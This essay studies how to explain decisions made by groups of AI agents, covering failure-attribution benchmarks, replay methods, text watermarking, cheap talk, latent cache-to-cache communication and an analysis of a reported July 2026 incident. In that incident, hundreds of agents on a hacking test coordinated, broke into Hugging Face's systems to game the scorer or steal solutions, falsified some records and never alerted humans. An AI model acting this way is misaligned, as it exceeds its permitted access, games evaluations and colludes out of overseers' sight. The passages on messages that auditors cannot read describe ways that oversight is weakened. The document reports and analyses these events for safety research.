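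Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the errors. It read the whole transcript at once, read it step by step until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the mistake. These are averages over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the research question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 54% | 9% |
| Step by step | 32% | 14% |
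| Repeated halving | 41% | 14% |
| Random guess | 21% | 12% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step, therefore come from different methods. Naming the agent is also easier than naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may speak many times, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. On the longest transcripts, step accuracy fell to nearly zero. The methods did better across Magentic-One's failures as a whole, where all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A bank with a hundred failures could use such a result to decide which agent to examine first, even if it couldn't trust the diagnosis of any single failure.

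The best step-level results reported in 2026 are somewhat higher. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, claim to beat the previous best by 3.45 percentage points on Magentic-One and 4.40 on the other systems. Their method traces information backwards through the transcript from the wrong final answer and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. From these it selects up to four candidate errors, and a language model judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

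However, neither the method nor the benchmark's annotators tested that judgment by correcting the step and running the agents again, so a high score on Who&When shows agreement with experts about what would have happened. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) likewise has a model estimate the effect of a correction by reasoning about the transcript. Developers can get more certain labels by creating failures deliberately. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 labels made by replaying part of a run and injecting one error. Developers then know where the error is, though a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one.

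### Whether every failure has one decisive error

The three members' unanimous refusal was a mistake, but correcting any single vote would have left a majority for refusing. No single vote was therefore the decisive error if the other members keep their votes. Zhang and colleagues' definition adds that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that later agents stop making mistakes of their own, then correcting the first vote also corrects the other two, and the first voter gets the blame for all three. Liao and colleagues let the later steps run as they would after the correction, so the first voter doesn't automatically get the blame for the other two votes.

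A failure can also have several decisive errors. If A and B had wrongly outvoted C, correcting either of them would have prevented the failure. Choosing the earlier error makes some sense in a hand-off, where later mistakes may follow from it. In a vote where the members answer separately, the order only reflects whose answer the software recorded first.

The earliest error may not be the best one to fix. Suppose one agent misreads a figure and a later agent, whose job is to check figures against the file, misses the error. Fixing the later agent might prevent many different failures. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether the proposed change works when the agents run again, and acknowledges that an effective change need not be at the earliest cause.

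*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested how far experts agree when they are not asked to reach a consensus. Three experts separately marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 transcripts. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent. Experts can differ because they expect different strategies. For example, one may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

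Disagreement among the experts makes a single label a poor standard for scoring a diagnosis. It doesn't prove that there is no correct answer, since the experts were also judging counterfactuals that nobody had run. In and colleagues ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, and compared this with a ranking built from several answers by a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-designed system and 0.79 on the others, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining models from different developers gave slightly better results.

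One paper concludes that models had seemed bad at this task mainly because of how the earlier benchmark, Who&When, scored them. That is probably part of the reason, but a ranking also earns partial credit where Who&When gives none, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

### Asking a simulator what would have happened

With a good simulator, an investigator can test what would have happened under different conditions instead of guessing. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to a road traffic simulator. When someone asks why a car changed lanes, the model proposes experiments, such as removing another car or making the first one stay in its lane. It reads the results and proposes more experiments, for up to ten rounds, then writes an explanation.

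In one scenario, a car cut in front of another and slowed down to turn, and the second car moved left to avoid slowing down. GPT-4.1 explained this correctly with simulations, but without them it said the second car moved left because the first had moved ahead and created space.

Across ten scenarios, the simulations raised the rated correctness of the explanations for all five language models, by about 8 to 21 per cent. A reader's predictions of a car's goal improved for four of the models, but predictions of its next action got worse for three. Claude 3.5, another language model, was the reader and rater instead of a person. Gyevnár and colleagues reported the highest-rated explanation from all the rounds, while the explanations without simulation had no rounds to choose from, so selection may account for some of the improvement.

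The method did poorly when other drivers behaved irrationally or a building hid a car. The language models never proposed an experiment with an irrational driver, apparently because they treated every driver as sensible. A simulator can only test the experiments that someone proposes. It also has to predict how the other agents will react, and five cars on a fixed road are easier to predict than a panel of language models.

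### Why a replay can mislead

The obvious way to simulate the panel is to run the panel itself. The investigator can delete B's comment, rerun the rest of the discussion and see whether the applicant gets the loan.

If the panel approves her when rerun without the comment, that may be due to chance, since a panel that refuses her in 70 of 100 unchanged reruns approves her in the other 30. The investigator has to compare many reruns with and without the comment, as with the sentences of a reasoning trace. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this by resampling one step and measuring how the outcomes shift. So far it has been validated only on synthetic examples with a known answer.

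Deleting B's comment also changes what the others write next, and the discussion may turn to something else. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid full reruns, since a later difference may be unrelated to the change under test. The investigator could hold the later messages fixed, but then C might reply to a comment that nobody made. Tang and colleagues' simulations have a similar limitation because they force the remaining agents to repeat their original actions. An agent that sold shares because another had sold them will still sell when the other doesn't. Reruns that let everyone react measure the total effect of B's comment, while holding the later messages fixed gets closer to its direct effect.

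Deleting B's argument also shortens the discussion, so one of the controls Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose is a neutral text of the same length.

The world outside the panel may have changed too. If the applicant has since paid off a debt, the credit agency will return a different report. Saved copies of the old answers help until the edited discussion leads an agent to request something it didn't request before. The original agents may also have changed something themselves. If one of them froze the applicant's account by mistake, deleting that step from the transcript doesn't unfreeze it, so the agents in the rerun find a frozen account with no record of why.

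The state that earlier agents leave behind can greatly affect whether later agents succeed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark in which coding agents repair a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when each repair started from a correct copy of the program, and 36.5 per cent when it started from whatever the previous repairs had left.

Restoring the exact state is harder than it seems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. The five restored copies of each state always behaved the same way. But when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states, and when tools failed 20 per cent of the time, they did so in 20 of the 24.

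Computers take such random numbers from a long fixed sequence. The original run had already used part of the sequence, while every copy began again at the start. Saving the position in the sequence removed all the differences. An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have concluded that the replay was accurate, and averaging over more copies wouldn't have helped. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) also says that averaging usually can't remove a systematic shift.

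It is unclear how much this error matters in practice. The script retried failed tools, so its final score was the same in every case, and nobody measured the effect on agents run by a language model. Investigators should still restore the run without any edit before testing one, and report how often the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing replay method that reports this figure. For models that a company hosts on its own servers, an exact match may be impossible, and the investigator would have to show that the restored and original runs give the same outcomes equally often.

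### Recovering who wrote what

All of these methods need a transcript. If only the letter survives, with no record of which agents wrote it, the investigator can't replay the process. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose having the agents mark their text as they write it. Each agent has a secret key, which software uses to make certain tokens slightly more likely. A reader wouldn't notice, but an auditor who holds all the keys can check which agent's pattern best fits each stretch of text, and where one agent stops and another begins.

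With four to six agents, this marking method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Language models that attributed unmarked text got less than a third right. Older marking methods, adapted for this task, reached 74 to 84 per cent, so the improvement on this measure is modest. The marks had no detectable effect on the agents' accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics.

Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from the Who&When transcripts and tried to diagnose the failures. The three methods from the original benchmark named the right agent at most 4 per cent of the time without marks and 22 to 24 per cent of the time with them. Nian and colleagues call the result with marks usable, but random guessing, which requires only a list of the agents, was right 29 per cent of the time when Zhang and colleagues tested it on what appear to be the same transcripts.

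The method also works only if every agent uses its key honestly from the start. Nian and colleagues don't consider agents that try to remove or forge the marks. Heavy rewriting also gradually erases the marks. If the fourth model rewrites the panel's comments as a letter in its own words, the marks will identify it as the author of every sentence, including those that give reasons it took from A, B and C.

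## What the messages between systems reveal

Before the bank's three models refused the applicant, they exchanged nine comments, and the software saved all of them. The investigator can read the comments in a few minutes, but he can't read the activations of any of the models. A panel of models that exchange comments might therefore be easier to understand than a single model. It might also be harder, because the refusal now depends on three networks he can't read instead of one.

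### The case that groups are easier to understand

Najarro and colleagues, who work on artificial life, defend the more hopeful view. Researchers in that field usually study large numbers of very simple parts, such as squares on a grid that follow a short table of rules. A language model is far too complicated to describe with such a table, so Najarro and colleagues suggest treating it as a biologist studying a whole animal treats a cell. They would set aside most of what happens inside each model and look at how the models interact.

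Much of that interaction is readable because the agents use ordinary language. They send messages and leave notes, shared files and records of tool calls. An observer can also ask an agent why it did something, which is impossible with a cell on a grid. In *Agents of Chaos*, one of the 2026 studies that Najarro and colleagues review, six agents kept their identities, memories and routines in plain text files, which software repeatedly added to their prompts. Their weights stayed the same, so the agents adapted mainly through changes to these files. An experimenter can delete a line from such a file and see what the agents do differently.

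Najarro and colleagues present a perspective and report no experiments of their own. In particular, they don't compare how well people can explain a group with how well they can explain one model. Their case seems to need three premises:

1. Whatever moves the group passes through its messages and shared files.
2. The messages mean what they seem to mean.
3. Someone can read them all.
4. So someone can find out from the record why the group acted as it did.

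### What the messages leave out

Suppose A, B and C are copies of one model, which training has biased against one postal district. Each reads the postcode in the applicant's file and marks her down. None of them needs to mention the postcode, and none does, because the others have the same bias. The panel would still refuse her if the investigator deleted any one of the nine comments, or all of them.

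Najarro and colleagues cite evidence from Ferrarotti and others that language models bring strong social habits from their training, which combine with whatever happens in the group. Agents may therefore appear to settle on a rule in conversation that they would have followed anyway. The investigator can check by running each agent separately. If all three refuse without seeing any comments, the discussion didn't produce their agreement.

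The comments also don't show what happens inside each member between reading and writing. If B mentions the missed payment and C then switches to "refuse", C may have responded to the missed payment itself or only to how confident B sounded. Rewording B's comment in a hesitant tone and running C again would help to show which.

Asking C directly is less reliable. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using conversation as an interpretability method. The model would keep track of what the user knows and actively help that person understand the model over many exchanges. They concede that this depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, so they think other methods suit high-stakes cases better. Zhu and colleagues add that the explanation depends on which questions somebody asks and in what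 order, so two auditors could get different accounts. A panel adds a further problem, because C has read everyone's comments and can repeat A's reason when the investigator asks why C refused.

Kim and colleagues also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A model that gave false reasons would then have to keep them consistent with changes it couldn't predict. They report no test of this proposal.

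### What agents say, believe and do

Even a complete set of messages would mislead the investigator if the members wrote things that didn't match their beliefs. "Belief" could mean what an agent's activations represent or a judgment it has written down for its own later use, and either can differ from what it tells the others. For example, B might note in its private file that the applicant's income looks sound, then tell the panel it has doubts about her income.

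In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' stated reasons, written beliefs and actions in poker. Six language models played Texas Hold'em against one another and against five simple programs with fixed styles. Before each action, a model wrote a short reason and filled in a structured record of its decision. After each hand, it updated a profile of every opponent, rating traits such as aggressiveness between 0 and 1. Language models then checked the reasons against the action and the game's figures, such as the chance of winning. A rule-based program made a separate check.

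The auditors called an explanation rationalised if it contained a contradiction or an implausible justification, or left out a belief that mattered to the decision. These are the shares for 2,427 decisions:

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, by model audit | Rationalised, by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
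| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex. Some of this decline may come from the audits. The auditing models agreed less with the rules in the later stages, so they may have found those stages difficult too. The rule-based program flagged all 278 actions classed as high-risk, which suggests that it counted risk itself as a fault, and such actions were more common late in a hand. Both audits also measure how well the reasons fit the action and the state of the game, not whether they match the computation.

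The written beliefs did affect what the models did. Wang and colleagues changed one trait in an opponent's profile and left the rest of the prompt alone, using the formula

$$p' = \sigma(\mathrm{logit}(p) + \delta)$$

where p is the old rating, logit is the inverse of the function σ from the probe equation, and δ is 2.5 in either direction. This is a large change, since it moves a rating of 0.5 to 0.92 or 0.08. The model then chose a different action about 26 per cent of the time, and nearly nine in ten of the shifts went the way one would expect from the new rating. The profile is text that the model reads, so the experiment doesn't reveal what its activations represent. But it does suggest that an agent's private notes are worth reading alongside its messages, because they can influence what it does.

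The profiles also showed that models can use the same word differently. The models soon agreed on which of the fixed-style players were aggressive, but kept disagreeing about which were tolerant of risk, even after watching similar play. If B and C on the loan panel come from different developers, C may misunderstand what B means by "high risk". Agents might also come to use ordinary phrases as signals that an outside reader wouldn't recognise.

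However, the poker players never sent each other messages and learned about one another only from their bets. The study therefore shows that reasons, written beliefs and actions can be inconsistent, but not how often agents mislead each other.

### When stated reasoning is cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody checks it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. If the sender gains from a false message, the receiver has much less reason to believe it.

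In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had one copy of GPT-4.1 play a trader who proposed trades and another play a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader could attach four claims in a fixed format, such as whether the risk was within the limit, plus a few words of explanation. With some probability, the risk manager audited the proposal by checking claims against the true figures.

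Suppose the trader gains V if a forbidden trade gets through and loses L if an audit exposes it. If the probability of detection is p, and we ignore the small cost of writing the claims, lying pays on average when

$$(1-p)V - pL > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{V}{V+L}$$

To make lying unprofitable, the risk manager has to catch at least a third of false claims when V = 1 and L = 2, and at least two thirds when V = 2 and L = 1.

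When the trader attached claims, the risk manager approved over 96 per cent of borderline trades, all of which were in fact allowed. When it attached none, approvals fell to between 9 per cent and zero, depending on how often audits took place. The experiment's rules explain much of this gap, because they required the risk manager to reject borderline proposals without claims unless the figures were comfortably safe.

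Fewer than 1 per cent of approved trades broke the rules in the main comparison, even without audits. Bańka and Chudziak attribute the low rate partly to the threat of an audit, but their inequality makes this doubtful. In the test of different incentives, audits took place 30 per cent of the time, so p could not exceed 0.3. Lying was therefore profitable in both cases above, yet only 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of approved trades broke the rules. GPT-4.1 may rarely have tried to cheat, or the approval rule may have screened out most bad proposals without an audit.

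They also claim that the trader exploits the channel when nobody audits it, but they report their test of different incentives only for the 30 per cent audit rate. The trader never wrote freely in any condition, so the experiment can't show that fixed claims are more trustworthy than prose.

The practical idea is still sensible. A field that marks the income as verified and gives the payslip number is much easier to audit than the sentence "I have checked her income", and the bank can check a random sample. The bank would learn from these checks whether B's claims are true, but not whether B's vote depended on them.

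### Who reads all the messages

A person can read nine comments, but a bank that handles a thousand applications a day would accumulate nine thousand comments daily. Najarro and colleagues describe an archive of millions of interactions, collected over several months, from Moltbook, a social network populated mainly by AI agents. Nobody will read all of that, so another model has to. In TerraLingua, a simulated society of agents, an "AI Anthropologist" reconstructs the society's history from its logs and the things its members made.

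The explanation then depends on the language model that reads the logs. In the poker study, auditing models were right 94.8 to 99.9 per cent of the time when judging whether a player had over- or underestimated an opponent's trait. When they instead scored how well the player's beliefs fitted the opponents' behaviour, the correlation with an objective measure ranged from 0.12 to 0.72, depending on the auditor. So a model that reads the bank's logs might reliably report that B overstated a risk, but the bank shouldn't place much trust in its score for how badly B overstated it.

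### The case that groups are harder to understand

Zhu and colleagues think that methods built for one model and one output miss much of what goes wrong in a group of agents. One problem is that an error can cause a failure several steps later. For example, an agent might misread a document at step 1, which limits the plan at step 3, leads to the wrong tool at step 5 and causes a failure at step 8. Even a perfect explanation of step 8 would show only a reasonable response to a bad situation, because the mistake happened at step 1.

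Another problem is that explanations of different parts don't fit together. A highlighted image, a set of attention weights and a log of tool calls may each be accurate, but there is no common scale for comparing an error in one with an error in another. Zhu and colleagues also mention systems that serve many users at once, where a single failure can go unnoticed among thousands of explanations for other requests.

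Their paper supports these arguments with examples and citations but contains no experiment. Other evidence supports the point about timing. Language models looking for the decisive error in a failed run almost never found the right step in the longest transcripts, and coding agents fixed far fewer bugs when they had to start from the code left by earlier repairs. The problem of simultaneous users seems less fundamental, because software can label every message with the request it belongs to.

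Zhu and colleagues also claim that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of what passes between agents. If so, the bank's nine saved comments are unusual, and in most systems there would be little to read. But the two sources cited for this claim, a paper on teams of agents in financial services and Kim and colleagues' proposal, don't appear to be surveys of deployed systems.

Their most technical argument concerns SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among a model's inputs. SHAP requires a value for every combination of parts. In a chain where one agent reads the file, another plans and a third acts, most combinations of agents can't work at all. Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that SHAP can't meaningfully assign credit in such a chain.

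This is partly right. The calculation still works, because one can give every broken chain a value of zero. But if all three agents are necessary, each gets exactly a third, whatever it did. The bank could learn more by replacing one agent with a weaker version instead of removing it.

Zhu et al. and Najarro et al. disagree less than it first appears. The messages within a group give an investigator evidence that a model working alone without messages wouldn't provide. But there is also more to explain in a group, and the investigator still can't see how each member gets from what it reads to what it writes. A short discussion with complete logs may well be easier to follow than one model's unexplained answer, but a long run with shared tools and missing logs probably won't be.

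### Messages without words

Najarro and colleagues' case depends on agents that write to each other, but developers are now building systems that use latent communication, in which one model passes internal vectors to another instead of text.

They usually pass the key-value cache. When a model reads a token, each attention layer computes two vectors for it, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the key to determine how much weight to give this one, and the value is the information it then brings in. The cache stores both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

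Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connected two different models through their caches. They call one the Sharer and the other the Receiver, and the exchange has four steps:

1. Both models read the same question, and each builds its own cache.
2. A small extra network, the fuser, combines matching layers of the two caches and computes a change to the Receiver's.
3. A gate at each layer, which training has set open or closed, determines whether to apply the change.
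4. The Receiver writes its answer using the altered cache.

For the Receiver's layer n, the new cache is

$$C'_n = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\; C^{S}_{g(n)}\big)$$

where C is the Receiver's cache, Cˢ is the Sharer's, g(n) is the matching layer in the Sharer, and F is the fuser with its gate. Training changes only the fuser, and both models keep their weights.

The main gain is in speed. In one pairing, the Sharer needed about 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens of advice, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds. Accuracy also rose. These are average scores over four sets of multiple-choice questions, with a Receiver of 0.6 billion weights and a Sharer of 0.5 billion:

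| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver with further training | 41.5% |
| Receiver with written advice from the Sharer | 42.6% |
| Receiver fused with a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Receiver fused with the Sharer | 48.0% |

Fusing the caches beat written advice by 5.4 percentage points, but the fuser had been trained on half a million examples, while the written-advice setup had no extra training. The Receiver also did nearly as well when paired with a copy of itself, so only about 1.5 points seem to come from using a different model as the Sharer. Fu and colleagues found similar advantages over text with other small models, and they acknowledge that a Sharer can mislead the Receiver if it misinterprets the question.

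In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) removed text from almost the whole process. In one arrangement, four copies of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. Each of the first three reads its instructions and then reasons without choosing any words. It takes the vector from its last layer, adjusts it with a fixed matrix so that it resembles an ordinary input, and feeds it back in as though it were the next token. After up to 80 such steps, software passes the agent's whole cache to the next agent.

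In tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, this improved accuracy over similar groups that used text by an average of 2.8 per cent for the chain and 4.6 per cent for specialists who report to a summariser. It also ran about four times as fast. The paper's headline gain of up to 14.6 per cent is over a single model. On individual tests, the chain scored between 1.6 percentage points lower and 5.4 points higher than the text version. Developers would therefore adopt the method mostly for its speed.

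Later work removes some of the practical obstacles. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that a suitably weighted average of the caches of two Qwen3 models of different sizes can outperform both models without a trained fuser. The two caches must have the same dimensions, and the tests used only models that split text into tokens the same way. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the same four roles, and each agent adds to the memory it inherits. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) includes methods for connecting models from different families.

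If the bank's panel worked this way, the log would contain the application and the word "refuse", with no comments in between. The software could save the caches, but that record would consist of millions of numbers. Fu and colleagues present this as a possible benefit for privacy, since the models can share information without exposing it as text. However, this would make the information hard to read for an auditor as well as an eavesdropper.

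Translating the vectors into words is also difficult, because a vector can represent several options at once, while a written word commits the model to one. Zou and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how models encode concepts, that writing out everything such vectors could carry would take very long texts. For their largest model, they put the ratio at about 471 tokens per step, so forty steps would correspond to nearly nineteen thousand tokens. These figures describe the vectors' capacity, and the model may use only a little of it.

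Zou and colleagues describe a "debug mode" that converts the latent steps into text. They also found that the vectors for these steps mostly occupy the same region as the vectors for words in written answers to the same medical questions, which suggests related content. But such a translation needs the same checks as any other description of activations.

The investigator can still experiment by building the planner's cache from a copy of the application without the missed payment, giving it to the critic and seeing whether the panel approves the loan. If it does, information about the payment travelled through the cache. He can learn this without being able to read the message, but he wouldn't know what else the cache contained.

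### Reading several models together

When the messages are missing or untrustworthy, the investigator could compare the members' activations. This might show that B represented the income as verified while telling the others it wasn't, or that C began to represent the missed payment only after B mentioned it.

Probes might also help locate where a joint conclusion forms. In the discrepancy check that the bank split between two agents, one agent reads the form and the other reads the credit report. If the investigator trains a powerful probe on both agents' activations combined, it will predict the flag, but only because the probe makes the comparison itself. A linear probe can't do that from the two separate answers, since no weighted sum of them is high exactly when they differ. If a linear probe on one agent's activations later succeeds on new cases, that agent has probably received the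 other's answer and compared the two.

This is fairly easy when the systems are copies of one model, because they have the same weights. A direction that represents a missed payment in A should also represent it in B and C, so one probe can serve for all three. The investigator should still test the probe on each member, because different instructions might change how a member encodes the file.

Models of different makes have different activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so a probe for one is useless on another without translation. Fu and colleagues trained a small network to map the cache of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model into that of a 0.6-billion-weight one. In a two-dimensional plot, the two models' original caches lay far apart. The translated cache fell within the smaller model's region but filled only part of it. Such plots can exaggerate large distances,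 and the success of simple averaging in *Think Before You Speak* suggests that models from the same family have more in common than the plot implies.

A translated cache can also fall in the right region and still be unusable. When Fu and colleagues replaced the Receiver's cache entirely with a translation of the Sharer's, the average score was 20.7 per cent, worse than guessing among four options. Keeping the Receiver's own cache and adding the Sharer's information to it raised the score to 44.9 per cent. An investigator who reads one model through a translation into another's space could easily be reading noise, or something the translating network added.

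These experiments used pairs of small models answering test questions, and aimed to improve the answers, not explain them. They therefore give little idea of how well joint reading would work on a panel of large models exchanging arguments about a loan. But they suggest that the bank's choice of models affects how much anyone can find out later. Three copies of one model would be the easiest to read together, but would probably also be the most likely to make the same mistake.

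## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack as a joint decision

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents at OpenAI exchanged tens of thousands of messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Outside investigators later studied the messages and the agents' reasoning traces, so the case is a good test of how much of a real joint decision anyone can reconstruct.

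The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that about 1,200 agents found one another through a shared internal service and turned it into a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, though some may have joined only briefly.

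About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so their agreement amounts to far fewer than 700 independent opinions.

### How the attack came together

The attack developed through the actions of individual agents, who never voted on whether to carry it out. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login credentials. A day later, another agent found some and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent got private data out of Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the result, and a third dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. The share of agents taking part then rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

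The attack was a joint conclusion, since each step used what another agent had posted. It combined a hand-off, a discussion and a shared memory. But it is hard to find a moment when the group decided anything. The agents invented some procedures for collective decisions, such as calling a hold or a veto, and often followed them. In one case, though, an agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. The records mostly contain hundreds of separate decisions to join, made in response to the same few messages. Explaining the attack means explaining those decisions and how they influenced one another.

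### What the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

Until the third visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they took 15 randomly sampled messages about the attack and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found three, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent.

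It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them, and another six to an agent in the set. They estimate they had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have missed most of what happened, including that agents had falsified some of the records.

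Neither METR nor OpenAI, in its own technical report on the incident, mentions anyone examining activations. The investigators couldn't send the research model a prompt, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. OpenAI's review covered the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs. So all the conclusions about why the agents acted depend on what the agents wrote, which can leave out the actual reason for an action.

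OpenAI may still be able to get better evidence, because it kept the research model's weights in restricted storage. It could feed the saved transcripts back through the model and record the activations at the point where an agent turned to the attack. Researchers could then test whether those activations represented the attack as forbidden, or as a way to please the other agents, and whether changing them would have changed the agent's next action.

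### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. But Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

The best evidence for METR's view is the order of events. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They held back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and METR believes the answers would have passed. The agents already had the answers when they attacked Hugging Face two days later.

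This rules out the simplest rival account, that the agents broke in to copy answers they didn't have. But an agent that expects an examiner to check its working still has a reason to steal a worked solution. METR points out that many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, which makes this motive less likely for them but not for the others.

There is also some direct evidence. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason it found:

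| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two tags, so the table can't show which account is right. Sol also assigned each agent a main motive, which was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30 per cent. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, and it warns that the two motives are often hard to tell apart, because an agent could seek the records of earlier attempts for several reasons.

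If these figures are roughly right, the agents had different motives for the attack. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and then coordinated much of the attack, wrote that it hoped to find what earlier agents had tried on its task. Others wanted the scorer's code. They could act together without sharing a reason, like the two members of the loan panel who refused the applicant on different grounds.

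METR's report says the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, and the hedge "seemed" suits this evidence. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood call it the main reason without that hedge.

### Why they joined an attack they knew was out of bounds

The agents' traces are strong evidence against the suggestion in Fortune's July article that they may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. They ran this check on only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it shows that agents often recognised the problem, but not what share of the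 700 did.

Recognising this rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another carried on but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset, calling it social engineering, and the other agent complied. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried.

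METR's explanation is that the agents expected the attack to be useful to everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Agents did share discoveries freely, and some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. However, Sol tagged only 21 of the 100 joiners as wanting to help others. Many of the volunteers also believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to an experiment after reasoning that its own chances were perhaps already close to zero.

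Direct orders don't seem to explain most of the decisions to join, because only a quarter of the agents that joined were tagged as having an assignment from another agent. But an agent may treat an urgent alert as an instruction without writing that down. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they responded to requests on the board. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow the investigators to pursue this.

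OpenAI's report makes that explanation more plausible. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the model. This is compatible with the reasons in the traces. An agent may have joined to learn about the scorer, and training may also have made it more likely to join, without any trace mentioning the training.

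How much the agents influenced one another is also unclear. Participation jumped after one agent demonstrated a working way in. The others may have joined because so many were joining, or because they found a proven attack more attractive. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some agents only about the breakthrough and others only that many agents were joining. METR didn't run this experiment and couldn't have without the research model.

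The investigators also couldn't compare agents that had used the board with the tens of thousands that never did, because the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used it. The figure of over 90 per cent describes agents that had already spent hours on a board devoted mostly to cheating, so it doesn't measure the chance that a typical copy of the model would join an attack.

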